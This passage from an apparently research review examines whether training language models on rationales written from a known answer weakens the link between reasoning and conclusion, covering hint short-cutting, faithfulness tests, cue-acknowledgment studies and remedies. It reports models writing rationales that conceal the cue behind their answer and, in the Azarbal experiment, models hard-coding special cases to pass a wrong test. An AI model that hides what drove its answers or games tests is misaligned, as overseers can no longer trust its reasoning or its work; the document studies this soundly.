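If all the rationales are of the first kind, the model does best by relying on them. If 70% are of the first kind, 20% of the second and 10% of the third, ignoring the rationale gives a lower average loss (0.74 bits) than relying on it (1.04 bits). A real model can mix the two strategies, so the shift from relying on rationales to ignoring them can be gradual. The answer filter doesn't prevent this shift, because it keeps any text that ends in the official answer. Each rationale of the second or third kind that passes the filter gives the model an example of a correct answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning before it.

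A rationale that states the answer without deriving it causes a different problem. The model can lower the second term by copying the answer from the rationale, so its answer does depend on the rationale. But the first term rewards the model for stating that answer from the question alone, so it still goes directly from question to answer while writing the rationale. This case may be common, since nearly half of the answer-conditioned rationales that Lee and colleagues collected stated the answer in the first fifth of the text.

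### Hint short-cutting

In the most extreme published example, a rationale about Billy waiting for his wife, the model argued for the airport and then chose the train station, the official answer.

Zelikman and colleagues call this "hint short-cutting". It came from experiments in which they left the hints visible in some of the training texts, so that the model would still be able to write rationales from a marked answer. In those texts the marked option was always the final answer, so the model could lower the second term of the loss to zero without using the question or the rationale. They write that the model appeared to pick up on this.

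The standard version of STaR removes the mark before training, so a model can't learn this shortcut from it. But a model trained without the worked examples gradually gets worse at using hints, and Zelikman and colleagues suggest that long training of that kind may need to include some hints. Including them to preserve this ability can also teach the model to bypass its reasoning.

Removing the mark creates its own problem. In a hinted rationale, the writer uses a cue without mentioning it. The courthouse rationale reached "center of town" because someone had marked that option, but it presents the choice as a conclusion about courthouses. A model trained on the text without the mark can't learn from it to conceal a cue, because the input contains no cue, but it can learn to write confident reasons that don't support the conclusion. When the mark stays in the training text, as in the short-cutting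 experiments, the training teaches concealment more directly, because the model sees the cue, the answer that matches it and a rationale that leaves it out.

This kind of mismatch can also occur without hints. One question in the crowdworkers' test asks what happens when people visit a museum with narrow halls. Before training, GPT-J wrote that crowding is a common problem in museums and chose "crowding", the correct answer. After training without the rationalization step, it wrote that the answer must be something that would give people sore feet and that people who feel cramped are likely to want to go elsewhere, then chose "crowding" again. "Sore feet" was one of the other options. Only the original model's rationale supports the answer.

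### Unreliable steps in a controlled setting

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, tested this mechanism on a task simple enough to control completely. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. Each training text has a question, one reasoning step and an answer:

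2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

In a chosen share of the texts, the researchers replaced the first number in the step with a random one and left the answer unchanged. For example, a text might read 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96. A model would answer 31 if it followed the step and 96 if it went back to the question. They also corrupted a number in some of the questions. To find out whether a trained model used the step or the question, they changed the step and checked whether the answer changed.

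Models trained on clean data based their answers on the reasoning step, although ignoring it would have fitted the data just as well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simple rules, since getting the answer from the step takes only a subtraction, while getting it from the question also takes a multiplication. As the researchers corrupted more of the steps in the training data, the models kept using the steps until the noise reached a critical level, then abruptly stopped.

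In one run, the researchers corrupted 10% of the steps and 1% of the questions. The model first learned the format, then learned to follow the step. Later it became very uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and in the end it answered from the question alone. The loss rewards this because, at those noise levels, the step is the corrupted one in about nine of ten disagreements. The model stayed in the uncertain phase when they corrupted steps and questions equally often, and it kept following the step when they corrupted mainly the questions.

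If enough rationales in an answer-conditioned set fail to support their answers, the set resembles the run with unreliable steps and clean questions. Nobody has measured how many fail. Hinted rationales made up about a tenth of STaR's pool on CommonsenseQA, but that figure can't be compared with the critical level in the arithmetic task, because some hinted rationales were sound and some unhinted ones were not. The corruptions in the arithmetic task were also random numbers, while a language model writing toward a known answer produces text that is at least on topic.

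Pengmei and colleagues found a similar separation without noise. They trained transformers on questions about an invented set of facts, with programs writing correct steps for every question. They measured the gap between how often the model got the final answer right and how often it got both the answer and all the steps right. On comparing and sorting tasks, the gap was near zero at first, opened in the middle of training as the model found a shortcut to the answers, and closed late in training. It was larger on harder versions.

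The two studies appear to disagree about long training. Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged fine-tuning may make reasoning less faithful, while Pengmei and colleagues recommend more training to align the steps and answers. The quality of the data probably explains much of the difference. If the steps always lead to the answer, a model can use them without becoming less accurate, and further training improves both steps and answers. If many steps are wrong, further training teaches the model to reach the answer without them. The studies also use different measures. Pengmei and colleagues' gap measures whether the steps are correct, and a model can write correct steps without using them.

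### Tests of the link

Researchers test whether a finished model's answers depend on its rationales by changing the rationale and observing the answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes four common ways of changing the rationale. A fifth test changes the prompt instead.

| Test | What the researchers do | Expected result if the answer depends on the reasoning |
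|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut off part of the rationale, such as a third, and ask for the answer | The answer often changes |
| Filler | Replace the rationale with dots | The answer often changes |
| Added mistake | Have another model insert an error | The answer changes to fit the error |
| Paraphrase | Have another model reword the rationale | The answer stays the same |
| Inserted cue | Add a suggested answer to the prompt | If the model adopts the suggestion, the rationale mentions it |

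The mistakes have to suit the task. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses wrong arithmetic in word problems, swapped names in logic puzzles and wrong nesting depths in bracket-matching problems.

The tests measure different properties, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three. A rationale is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A hinted rationale that names the marked option is sufficient, because a reader can tell the answer from it, but it isn't complete, because it omits the mark. It probably isn't necessary either, because the mark was still in the prompt and the writer would have given the marked answer even with a different rationale.

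One of these tests, corrupting a step, has a serious flaw for rationales in STaR's style, because nearly all of them end with a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is tree". According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), corrupting a step in such texts mostly shows where the answer is written, not where the model works it out. If researchers corrupt an earlier step and leave the last sentence alone, the model can copy the answer from that sentence, so the earlier step looks irrelevant even if it mattered when the model wrote the text. The paper recommends checking how often the model answers correctly from the question alone, recording the format of the rationales and corrupting every position in turn. Its claims cover open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

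For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 rationales from four models. Of the 790 with correct answers, the experts judged 185, or 23%, to be unfaithful. They attributed about 42% of all the unfaithful rationales to post-hoc reasoning and most of the rest to breaks in the logic. The experts agreed closely with each other. Since they saw only the text, they could identify signs of post-hoc reasoning but couldn't confirm what produced an answer.

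### Results for existing models

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this question. The researchers asked eight models to answer multiple-choice questions before and after writing a rationale. The questions covered common sense, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science, among other subjects.

| Type of model | Answers that changed after the rationale |
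|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests) | 25% |
| Reasoning (trained further with reinforcement learning) | 24% |
| Distilled (fine-tuned on text from a stronger reasoning model) | 65% |

They also recorded the model's confidence in its final answer after each step. For instruction-tuned models, confidence was mostly flat, as one would expect if the rationale justified a choice the model had already made. Confidence changed more on the graduate-level science questions, though often the answer didn't improve. For distilled models, confidence rose during the rationale and often jumped near the end, frequently at the last step.

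The distilled models are the most relevant here because, like a model trained with STaR, they learned from written rationales. Their answers changed most often, and many of the changes corrected mistakes, so fine-tuning on another model's rationales doesn't have to loosen the link between reasoning and conclusion. But DeepSeek R1 wrote both the reasoning and the answers that these models learned from, rather than justifying answers it had been given, so the result can't be extended to answer-conditioned text.

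Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpret the late jump in confidence as a sign that the models needed the whole rationale. It could also mean that the models read the answer from the last step, where it is stated. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, since a model may consider alternatives and return to its first choice. The distilled models also started out less certain, which leaves more room for change.

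In the same study, the researchers added a cue to the prompt, either a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain option or a hidden-looking tag containing an answer, and examined the cases in which the model switched to the suggested option. They expected the model to be confident in that option from the start when its rationale didn't mention the cue. The reasoning models were confident from the start whether or not their rationales mentioned it. In two of the distilled models, however, the rationales often led step by step to the suggested option without mentioning the cue. Whether a rationale mentions the cue is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the rationale influenced the answer.

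Those distilled models behaved much like a model given STaR's hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives an example of this, in which a model was asked whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a cue, the model wrote that mercury's "high viscosity" would resist the coin, and answered no. When the prompt said that a professor favored the other option, it wrote that mercury's "very low viscosity" would let the flow carry the coin along, and answered yes. According to the paper's title, a rationale can be faithful without naming the hint. This is reasonable if "faithful" means only that the answer follows from the reasoning. The second rationale is not faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because it leaves out what made the model change its description of mercury.

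### How often models mention a cue

The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, as reported by Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. The researchers inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The rationales that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer on average than those that did.

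Young repeated the test with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. The models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than the number of parameters did, which suggests that training can change this behavior. The rates also depend on how the cases are judged, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

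In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young looked separately at the models' thinking text and the answer shown to the user. In 11.8% of 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, neither text acknowledged the hint. The visible answer omitted it more than half the time. A training set built from visible answers alone would therefore contain many rationales that omit the reason for their conclusions, even if its builder didn't supply the answers.

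Young describes two findings by other researchers that are closer to STaR's situation. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. STaR's hint is always helpful as judged by the official answer, so hinted rationales may rarely mention it. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. That reward, like STaR's answer filter, depended only on the outcome.

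These studies show how often current models omit a cue. None of them compares a model before and after training on rationales written from a known answer, so they don't show whether this kind of training makes the omission more common.

### Writing under one prompt and training under another

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) removed part of the prompt before training, as STaR's rationalization step removes the hint, but for a different purpose. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which the researchers call a hack.

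1. They told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only honest ones. A second model checked the solutions, and the researchers inspected them by hand, which left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

The trained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, even though every solution it had trained on was honest. When the researchers kept the encouraging instruction in the training prompt, the model hacked less often.

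The reasoning in the examples probably caused part of the effect. Half of the rationales mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model had to write a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, and one test incorrectly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy that test, then wrote the correct function. The function passed the filter, and training reinforced the reasoning about satisfying the test along with the correct code.

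When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The effect therefore probably does not depend entirely on a hidden signal that only the model that wrote the examples could pick up.

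For STaR, this means that filtering on outcomes doesn't remove a prompt's influence from the text written under it. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that such training stops the reasoning from affecting the answer. A commenter on the post suggested that models tend to keep their final answers consistent with their reasoning, so training them to think about the tests also changes the code they write. If so, the reasoning still affected the conclusion after training, and the bad habit spread to the code that way. The researchers have not run the most useful control, training on the honest solutions without the rationales. In later work, Azarbal and others reversed the arrangement by collecting responses under prompts that discourage misbehavior and training under prompts that tolerate it.

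### The missing comparison

A direct test would train one copy of a model on rationales written without the answer and another on rationales written from the known answer, using the same questions, and then truncate, corrupt and add cues to both models' rationales. A limited search found no such experiment. Peng and colleagues trained students on both kinds of text, but compared the quality of the students' responses. Lee and colleagues matched the two kinds of rationale problem by problem and compared the texts and their effect on distillation.

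The rest of the evidence is therefore indirect and consistent with opposite predictions. People who regard these rationales as sound inference can cite Wang and colleagues' clean data, from which models learned to follow the steps, while critics can cite the noisy data and hint short-cutting. Settling their disagreement about the link requires knowing how many answer-conditioned rationales support their conclusions, and none of the comparisons of the two kinds of text has counted them.

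### Questions too hard to answer at once

The link between reasoning and conclusion is at risk only if the model can answer directly from the question. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1% when it ignores the rationale has a loss of 6.6 bits, but reading a sound rationale brings the loss close to zero. On such questions the second term strongly favors using the rationale. Wang and colleagues confirmed part of this by making their questions harder without changing the step. Models then tolerated more corrupted steps before ignoring them.

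Pengmei and colleagues have the clearest results. Their models learned all the individual facts, but trained on multi-step questions about only 90% of the invented people and things. The table gives accuracy on questions about the other 10%.

| Task | Trained on answers alone | Trained on steps and answers | Steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of three values | 91% | 96% | 95% |
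| Sort three items by value | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Follow a chain of two facts | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the one item that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |

Some questions required following a chain of facts, such as from Alice to her employer, to the city of its headquarters, to the country. The answer-only model never solved these questions for new people, while the model that wrote each link first always did. When the researchers traced which parts of the network's processing determined the answer, they found that it clearly depended on the sequence of steps for this task. They found no such pattern in the models that wrote steps for sorting or finding the highest value.

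For the questions in the last row, the model usually listed the candidates for each condition correctly but almost never identified the item that appeared in both lists. The link between reasoning and conclusion failed because the last inference was too hard and no shortcut was available.

Even when a model can't learn a task by training on answers alone, it may not use the reasoning it writes. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models needed to write something before the path, but it didn't have to be a valid search of the maze they were given.

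STaR's hinted questions could either strengthen or loosen the link between reasoning and conclusion. The model failed these questions without a hint, so it can't easily reach the answer directly, and training on a sound rationale would teach it to rely on its reasoning. But the same model writes the rationale, which makes a sound one less likely. If the model can't work out the answer from either the question or the rationale, it can lower its loss on the answer only by memorizing it.

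## Ways to make rationales depend less on the answer

Critics say hinted rationales are flawed because they depend on the answer. If they are right, students should learn more from rationales that depend less on the answer. Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence by changing the prompt, filtering the rationales, hiding part of the solution, and changing how the student trains. Each remedy tests the critics' claim, but most also change something else, such as the model that writes the rationales.

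### Writing again without the answer

The simplest remedy is to leave the answer out of the prompt and use it only for checking. ByteDance's developers did this in 2025 for UI-TARS, a model that operates a computer by clicking and typing. They had records of correct actions but not of the reasoning behind them, and a model that sees the correct action can write a thought that fits it only superficially. So in "thought bootstrapping", the model sees the task and the screen but not the recorded action. It writes several thoughts, each followed by an action, and the developers keep a thought whose action matches the record.

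This is rejection sampling, which draws from the posterior over rationales, and TRICE replaces its hinted rationales in the same way. The kept rationales still depend on the answer, because the answer decides which ones survive. If each rationale leads to one definite answer, the divergence between the kept rationales and those the model writes unaided is

KL( p(r | x, y) ‖ p(r | x) ) = log₂ [ 1 / p(y | x) ] bits

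Regeneration diverges from the model's own distribution by 1 bit over the whole rationale for a question that the model gets right half the time, and by 6.6 bits for one that it gets right once in a hundred attempts. Any other method whose rationales always end in the correct answer must diverge at least as much, because it puts all its probability on texts to which the model gives a total probability of only p(y | x). A hinted prompt can therefore at best match regeneration on this measure, and some train-inference mismatch is unavoidable on hard questions, whoever writes the rationale.

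Peng and colleagues ran the closest test of this remedy, using 16,000 chat requests, which have no single correct reply to check against. For each request, the teacher wrote three rationales and replies from the question alone and kept the one it judged best. Students trained on these scored 46.7, compared with 44.0 for students whose rationales came from the standard prompt, which shows the teacher the answer. With another teacher, the scores were 39.2 and 35.4. The first group presumably also learned the teacher's own replies instead of the polished reference replies, which makes their lead more notable.

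Regeneration is no help on questions the model never solves.

### Outlining the steps first

If the answer has to stay in the prompt, a remedy must change how the model uses it. Forbidding the model to reveal the answer doesn't stop the rationale from depending on it. Peng and colleagues propose an alternative called Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning.

1. The model sees the question and the answer and writes a skeleton, usually of 6 to 12 lines. Each line has one of eight tags, such as PLAN, INFR (infer), EVAL (check) or BTRK (backtrack), and a short description of an operation without its result. A line may say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5".
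2. The model sees the question, the answer and the skeleton, and writes one paragraph of reasoning for each line.

A good skeleton for factoring 8,633 might have the writer estimate the square root, look for a nearby square that differs from 8,633 by another square, and derive the factors from the two squares. The line "test 89" would break the rules because it gives away a factor without giving a reason to try it.

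Compared with the standard prompt, the skeleton lowered trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 33.3 and probabilistic anchoring from 52.3 to 40.8. Peng and colleagues then trained students on each kind of rationale. In another version, they first fine-tuned the writer, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to produce skeletons reliably. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Rationales used in training | ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
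|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Standard prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Ban on revealing the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Ban with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The skeleton scored higher than the bans on every test, as critics would predict if dependence on the answer causes the harm. But anchoring is only loosely related to accuracy. The bans increased trajectory anchoring, but they raised the ArenaHard score by up to two points and lowered the MultiChallenge score by up to five. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the skeleton prompt alone gave the same AIME score as the standard prompt (56.7), and the fine-tuned writer raised it to 59.2.

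Students trained on skeleton-guided rationales also outscored students trained on rationales written without the answer. In the comparison on 16,000 requests, they scored 48.2, against 46.7 for students trained on the best of three answer-blind attempts. With the other teacher, the scores were 39.6 and 39.2. With the fine-tuned writer, the skeleton-guided scores rose to 55.1 and 44.0. The writer of these students' rationales could see the answer throughout.

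The fine-tuned writer's results are harder to interpret, because its training material came from Qwen3-Max. That model wrote reasoning for a set of requests and answers, the 235-billion-parameter model cut the reasoning into tagged steps, and the researchers fine-tuned the writer on the result. Part of the gain may therefore come from imitating Qwen3-Max's reasoning. The student's training objective is also puzzling:

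L = −log p(S | x, y) − log p(r | x, y, S)

Here S is the skeleton. As written, both terms give the student the answer y, which it won't have when it is tested.

Peng and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time from the version with the fine-tuned writer.

| Version | ArenaHard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Without the tags | 55.8 | 54.2 |
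| Without the descriptions of operations | 53.4 | 52.8 |
| Skeleton and reasoning written together | 52.2 | 51.6 |
| Standard prompt | 50.8 | 49.5 |

Writing the skeleton and the reasoning together removed most of the gain, even though the model was given the same answer, so planning before writing evidently matters. Peng and colleagues report only accuracy for these versions, so we can't tell whether planning helps by reducing anchoring or by producing better-organized text.

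### How much of the answer still gets through

The model can still see the answer while it writes the reasoning, and Peng and colleagues did not test a version that hides it at that point. In a related test, they swapped the visible answer for another, had the model write the rationale again and measured how much the text changed. The change was 0.812 under the standard prompt and 0.799 with the skeleton on a measure of word order, and 0.903 and 0.856 on a measure of shared content words. The skeleton made the rationale slightly less sensitive to the particular answer in the prompt.

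The timing also changed. After the first quarter of the text, a skeleton-guided rationale had increased the predictability of the reference reply about two and a half times as much as a standard rationale had, but by the end it had revealed about a fifth less. A student that reads the plan early gets information about the reply sooner, even if it gets less overall.

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on what the skeleton itself can transmit. By the chain rule for mutual information (the information that one variable carries about another),

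I(y; r | x) ≤ I(y; S | x) + I(y; r | x, S)

The first term on the right measures how much the skeleton reveals about the answer, and the second measures how much the reasoning adds. With eight possible tags, each line's tag can convey at most 3 bits, so a ten-line skeleton conveys at most 30 bits, plus whatever leaks through its length and the descriptions. This is very little compared with the information in a chat reply of several paragraphs, but a skeleton within this limit could still give away a short answer entirely. An AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only about 10 bits to specify. The second term has no such limit, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

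### Keeping only text that reads as independent

Khanna and colleagues left the answer in the prompt for each security alert that the model misclassified, and used a judge to try to stop the resulting rationales from citing the given label as their reason.

1. The original model, before any fine-tuning, reads the alert with its correct label and writes three analyses. The prompt tells it to cite specific evidence, such as the command that started a process, and forbids it to mention that it was told the label.
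2. A larger model scores each analysis from 1 to 5 for how far it reads as genuine independent analysis.
3. The researchers keep analyses that score 3 or more and attach the correct label to them.

Because the label comes from the dataset and not from the analysis, every example passes the answer filter, even when the evidence in its analysis supports a different label. Detecting that mismatch therefore depends entirely on the judge.

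The judge's instructions mostly concern how the text reads. An analysis gets the lowest score if it refers to being told the answer, cites no specific values from the alert, breaks off early or opens with phrases such as "Let me" or "We need to". Scores from 2 to 4 depend on how many pieces of evidence the analysis examines and how deeply, and only the description of a 5 mentions a well-supported conclusion. The requirement to cite specific values tests more than plausibility, because a reader can check them against the alert. But an analysis can quote the alert accurately and still draw a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

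A simple control would be to have the writer defend the wrong label for some alerts and count how many of those analyses the judge keeps. If the judge kept about as many as it does for the right label, the score would not measure whether the evidence favors the conclusion. Khanna and colleagues report no such control. They also penalize openings that are common in deliberation, which could teach the student to sound certain from the first sentence.

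Accuracy on new alerts rose from 66.1% to 76.0% after self-training. Reinforcement learning without self-training reached 81.7%, and the two together reached 82.6%. Adding self-training made a larger difference at very high precision, where the combination identified 53.0% of malicious alerts and reinforcement learning alone identified 44.8%. Khanna and colleagues did not run self-training without the hinted analyses, or with hinted analyses that no judge had filtered, so it is unclear how much the hinted analyses or the filtering contributed.

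They wanted the model's reasoning to be readable because security analysts read it. At an earlier stage, they rejected a prompt that reached 87.5% accuracy on validation data, because it relied on rigid numerical thresholds that produced unhelpful explanations, and chose one that reached 72.0%. This is a reasonable choice for a tool that people supervise, but it makes it more important to know whether the explanations are faithful.

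### Showing the teacher less than the solution

In self-distillation, a copy of the model with extra information (the teacher) scores the attempts of a copy without it (the student). Researchers can make rationales depend less on the answer by changing what information the teacher gets. Robert and Qader propose a criterion from robotics, that the teacher's extra information will help the student if the student can reconstruct it from the input it will have in use. For example, a driving program that is given the exact position of every car can teach one that has only a camera, because the camera image contains most of that information.

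By this criterion, a bare answer is the riskiest kind of help, and a plan or hint is safer. The criterion also needs a measure of difficulty, because a student can in principle reconstruct the answer to any well-posed question by solving it. The minimum divergence calculated above, log₂ [1 / p(y | x)], is one candidate. It is small when the student often finds the answer alone.

Robert and Qader describe two experiments that bear on the criterion. In one, Yu and colleagues had a strong teacher train a weaker student, giving the teacher one of four kinds of help or none, and tested the student on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Students scored 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer and 63.0 when it had no help. They scored highest, 71.3, when the teacher had step-by-step hints that left the calculations undone. The result favors intermediate help over the bare answer, but it may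 not hold when the teacher is a copy of the student, which lacks some of a strong teacher's abilities.

Kara and Ersoy used self-distillation. In one condition the teacher saw the reference solution, and in another it saw a critique that repeated the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Average accuracy with the critique was 5.27 points higher than with the solution and 16.11 points higher than with reinforcement learning. They found that the solution changed the teacher's predictions at every token, even where the student was right, while the critique changed them only at the errors.

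However, a separate critic model had to find and correct the errors, which added new information. Earlier tests found that informed teachers seldom identified where an attempt first went wrong, so the critique may have worked because it located the mistake rather than because it revealed less about the solution.

Other methods adjust how much of the solution the teacher follows. One of them, AR-OPD, combines a teacher that has seen only the first half of the reasoning with a teacher that has seen everything:

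q = p_half + 0.6 · (p_full − p_half)

If the first teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 15% and the second gives it 5%, the student's target is 9%. Robert and Qader report that this reduced the number of shortcuts, as counted by the method's developers, by more than 20%. Another method, ATESD, adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees during training according to how quickly the student improves. It raised average accuracy by 0.95 to 2.33 points, and its developers found that showing the teacher the whole solution was not reliably the best choice. Teachers that saw only a list of criteria for a good answer preserved the variety of the student's reasoning but barely improved the student's accuracy.

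### Replacing the solution with the structure of the problem

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, using the training objective from *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, which is by a different group. Before training, a separate model turned each reference solution into four fields: the starting facts, the goal, the constraints, and an ordered list of operations with the conditions for each and the state it produces.

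If the problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, the outline would give the expression and the point as starting facts and the derivative's value at that point as the goal. It would then list two operations, differentiating each term to get a linear expression and substituting the point to get a number. The teacher would see this outline without the final answer, 14.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 and measured average accuracy on three mathematics competitions. The last two columns show how much higher students scored with the structure-informed teacher than with a teacher that saw the full solution.

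| Model | Before training | Full solution | Problem structure | Lead, best checkpoint for each competition | Lead, one checkpoint per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7% | 41.1% | 43.1% | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.8% | 61.7% | 64.3% | +2.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 63.6% | 65.4% | +1.8 | +0.7 |

The accuracies in the table are from the best checkpoint for each competition, chosen using that competition's own results. When each method used a single checkpoint for all three competitions, the average lead was zero. At those checkpoints, the share of problems solved at least once in 12 attempts was 4.4 points higher for the largest model and 4.4 points lower for the smallest.

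They also tested altered outlines on the 4-billion-parameter model. An outline from a different problem left accuracy at 61.8%, the same as before training. Putting the steps in an incoherent order gave 62.2%, and removing the field names gave 63.6%. These results suggest that the teacher needs relevant and coherent guidance, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that an unrelated solution did about as well as the right one. However, the differences here are about as large as the effect of choosing checkpoints.

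The clearest difference was how often the students referred to a reference solution, answer key or hint that they didn't have. On new problems, 2.2% of responses did so after training with the full solution and 0.4% after training with the structure. On training problems, the figures were 3.0% and 0.5%. This measure counts only explicit references, but it shows that students can learn a habit from the teacher that makes sense only for a writer who has the solution, and that showing the teacher less reduces it.

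### Making the answer follow the rationale

SCOTT, a distillation method from 2023, leaves the answer in the prompt and works on the link between reasoning and conclusion. The teacher writes a rationale for the correct answer y, choosing each token by a score that also involves a wrong or blank answer y′:

log p(r_t | x, y, r_<t) + log [ p(r_t | x, y, r_<t) / p(r_t | x, y′, r_<t) ]

The second term favors tokens that the correct answer makes more likely, to avoid rationales that would fit any answer, like the one about the courthouse. This increases the rationale's dependence on the answer, which the skeleton is meant to reduce.

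The student then trains on two kinds of text. Some texts contain a rationale for the correct answer, followed by that answer. Others have a special marker and contain a rationale that the teacher wrote for a wrong answer, followed by that wrong answer. In the grapes question, the rationale might support "fruit basket", and the student would be trained to give that answer. If the student ignored the rationale and gave "fruit basket" a probability of 10%, its loss on that answer would be 3.3 bits, so training would strongly push it to use the rationale.

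SCOTT's students were about as accurate as students from ordinary distillation, but their answers followed their rationales more closely. The method doesn't make the rationales correct, so a student that relies on a bad one will give a bad answer. It shows that rationales anchored to a known answer and students that tend to ignore their own reasoning are separate problems.

Counterfactual Simulation Training, from February 2026, rewards faithfulness more directly. The model earns a reward if a second model can use its rationale to predict how it will answer altered versions of the question. Suppose the altered courthouse question moves the mark from "center of town" to "capital city". GPT-J would probably follow the mark, but the second model could not predict this from a rationale that mentions only courthouses. If GPT-J wrote that it had used the mark, the second model could predict the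 new answer, and GPT-J would earn the reward.

Khanna and colleagues' judge would discard that rationale, which would not help a student that will have no hint. It is therefore better to reward faithfulness in the rationales the student writes after training than in the hinted rationales it learns from.

### What the successes imply

The bans left the dependence in place and gave mixed results, while the skeleton reduced it and did better on every test of Qwen3-8B. But even with the best version, that model scored 25.8 points lower on AIME than before training. Either much of the dependence remains, or most of the loss has another cause, such as the lack of competition mathematics in the training data.

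People who regard these rationales as inference can cite the skeleton-guided students, which outscored the answer-blind ones. The answer seems to be useful evidence when the writer first has to turn it into a plan. But they also have to explain why, in Yu and colleagues' comparison, a teacher given only the answer did worse than a teacher with no help.

The view that only the student's learning matters fits the removal experiments best, since writing the plan and the reasoning together removed most of the gain even though the answer was just as visible. But this view gives no reason to prefer SCOTT to ordinary distillation, because the two methods' students were about equally accurate and differed in whether their answers followed from what they wrote.
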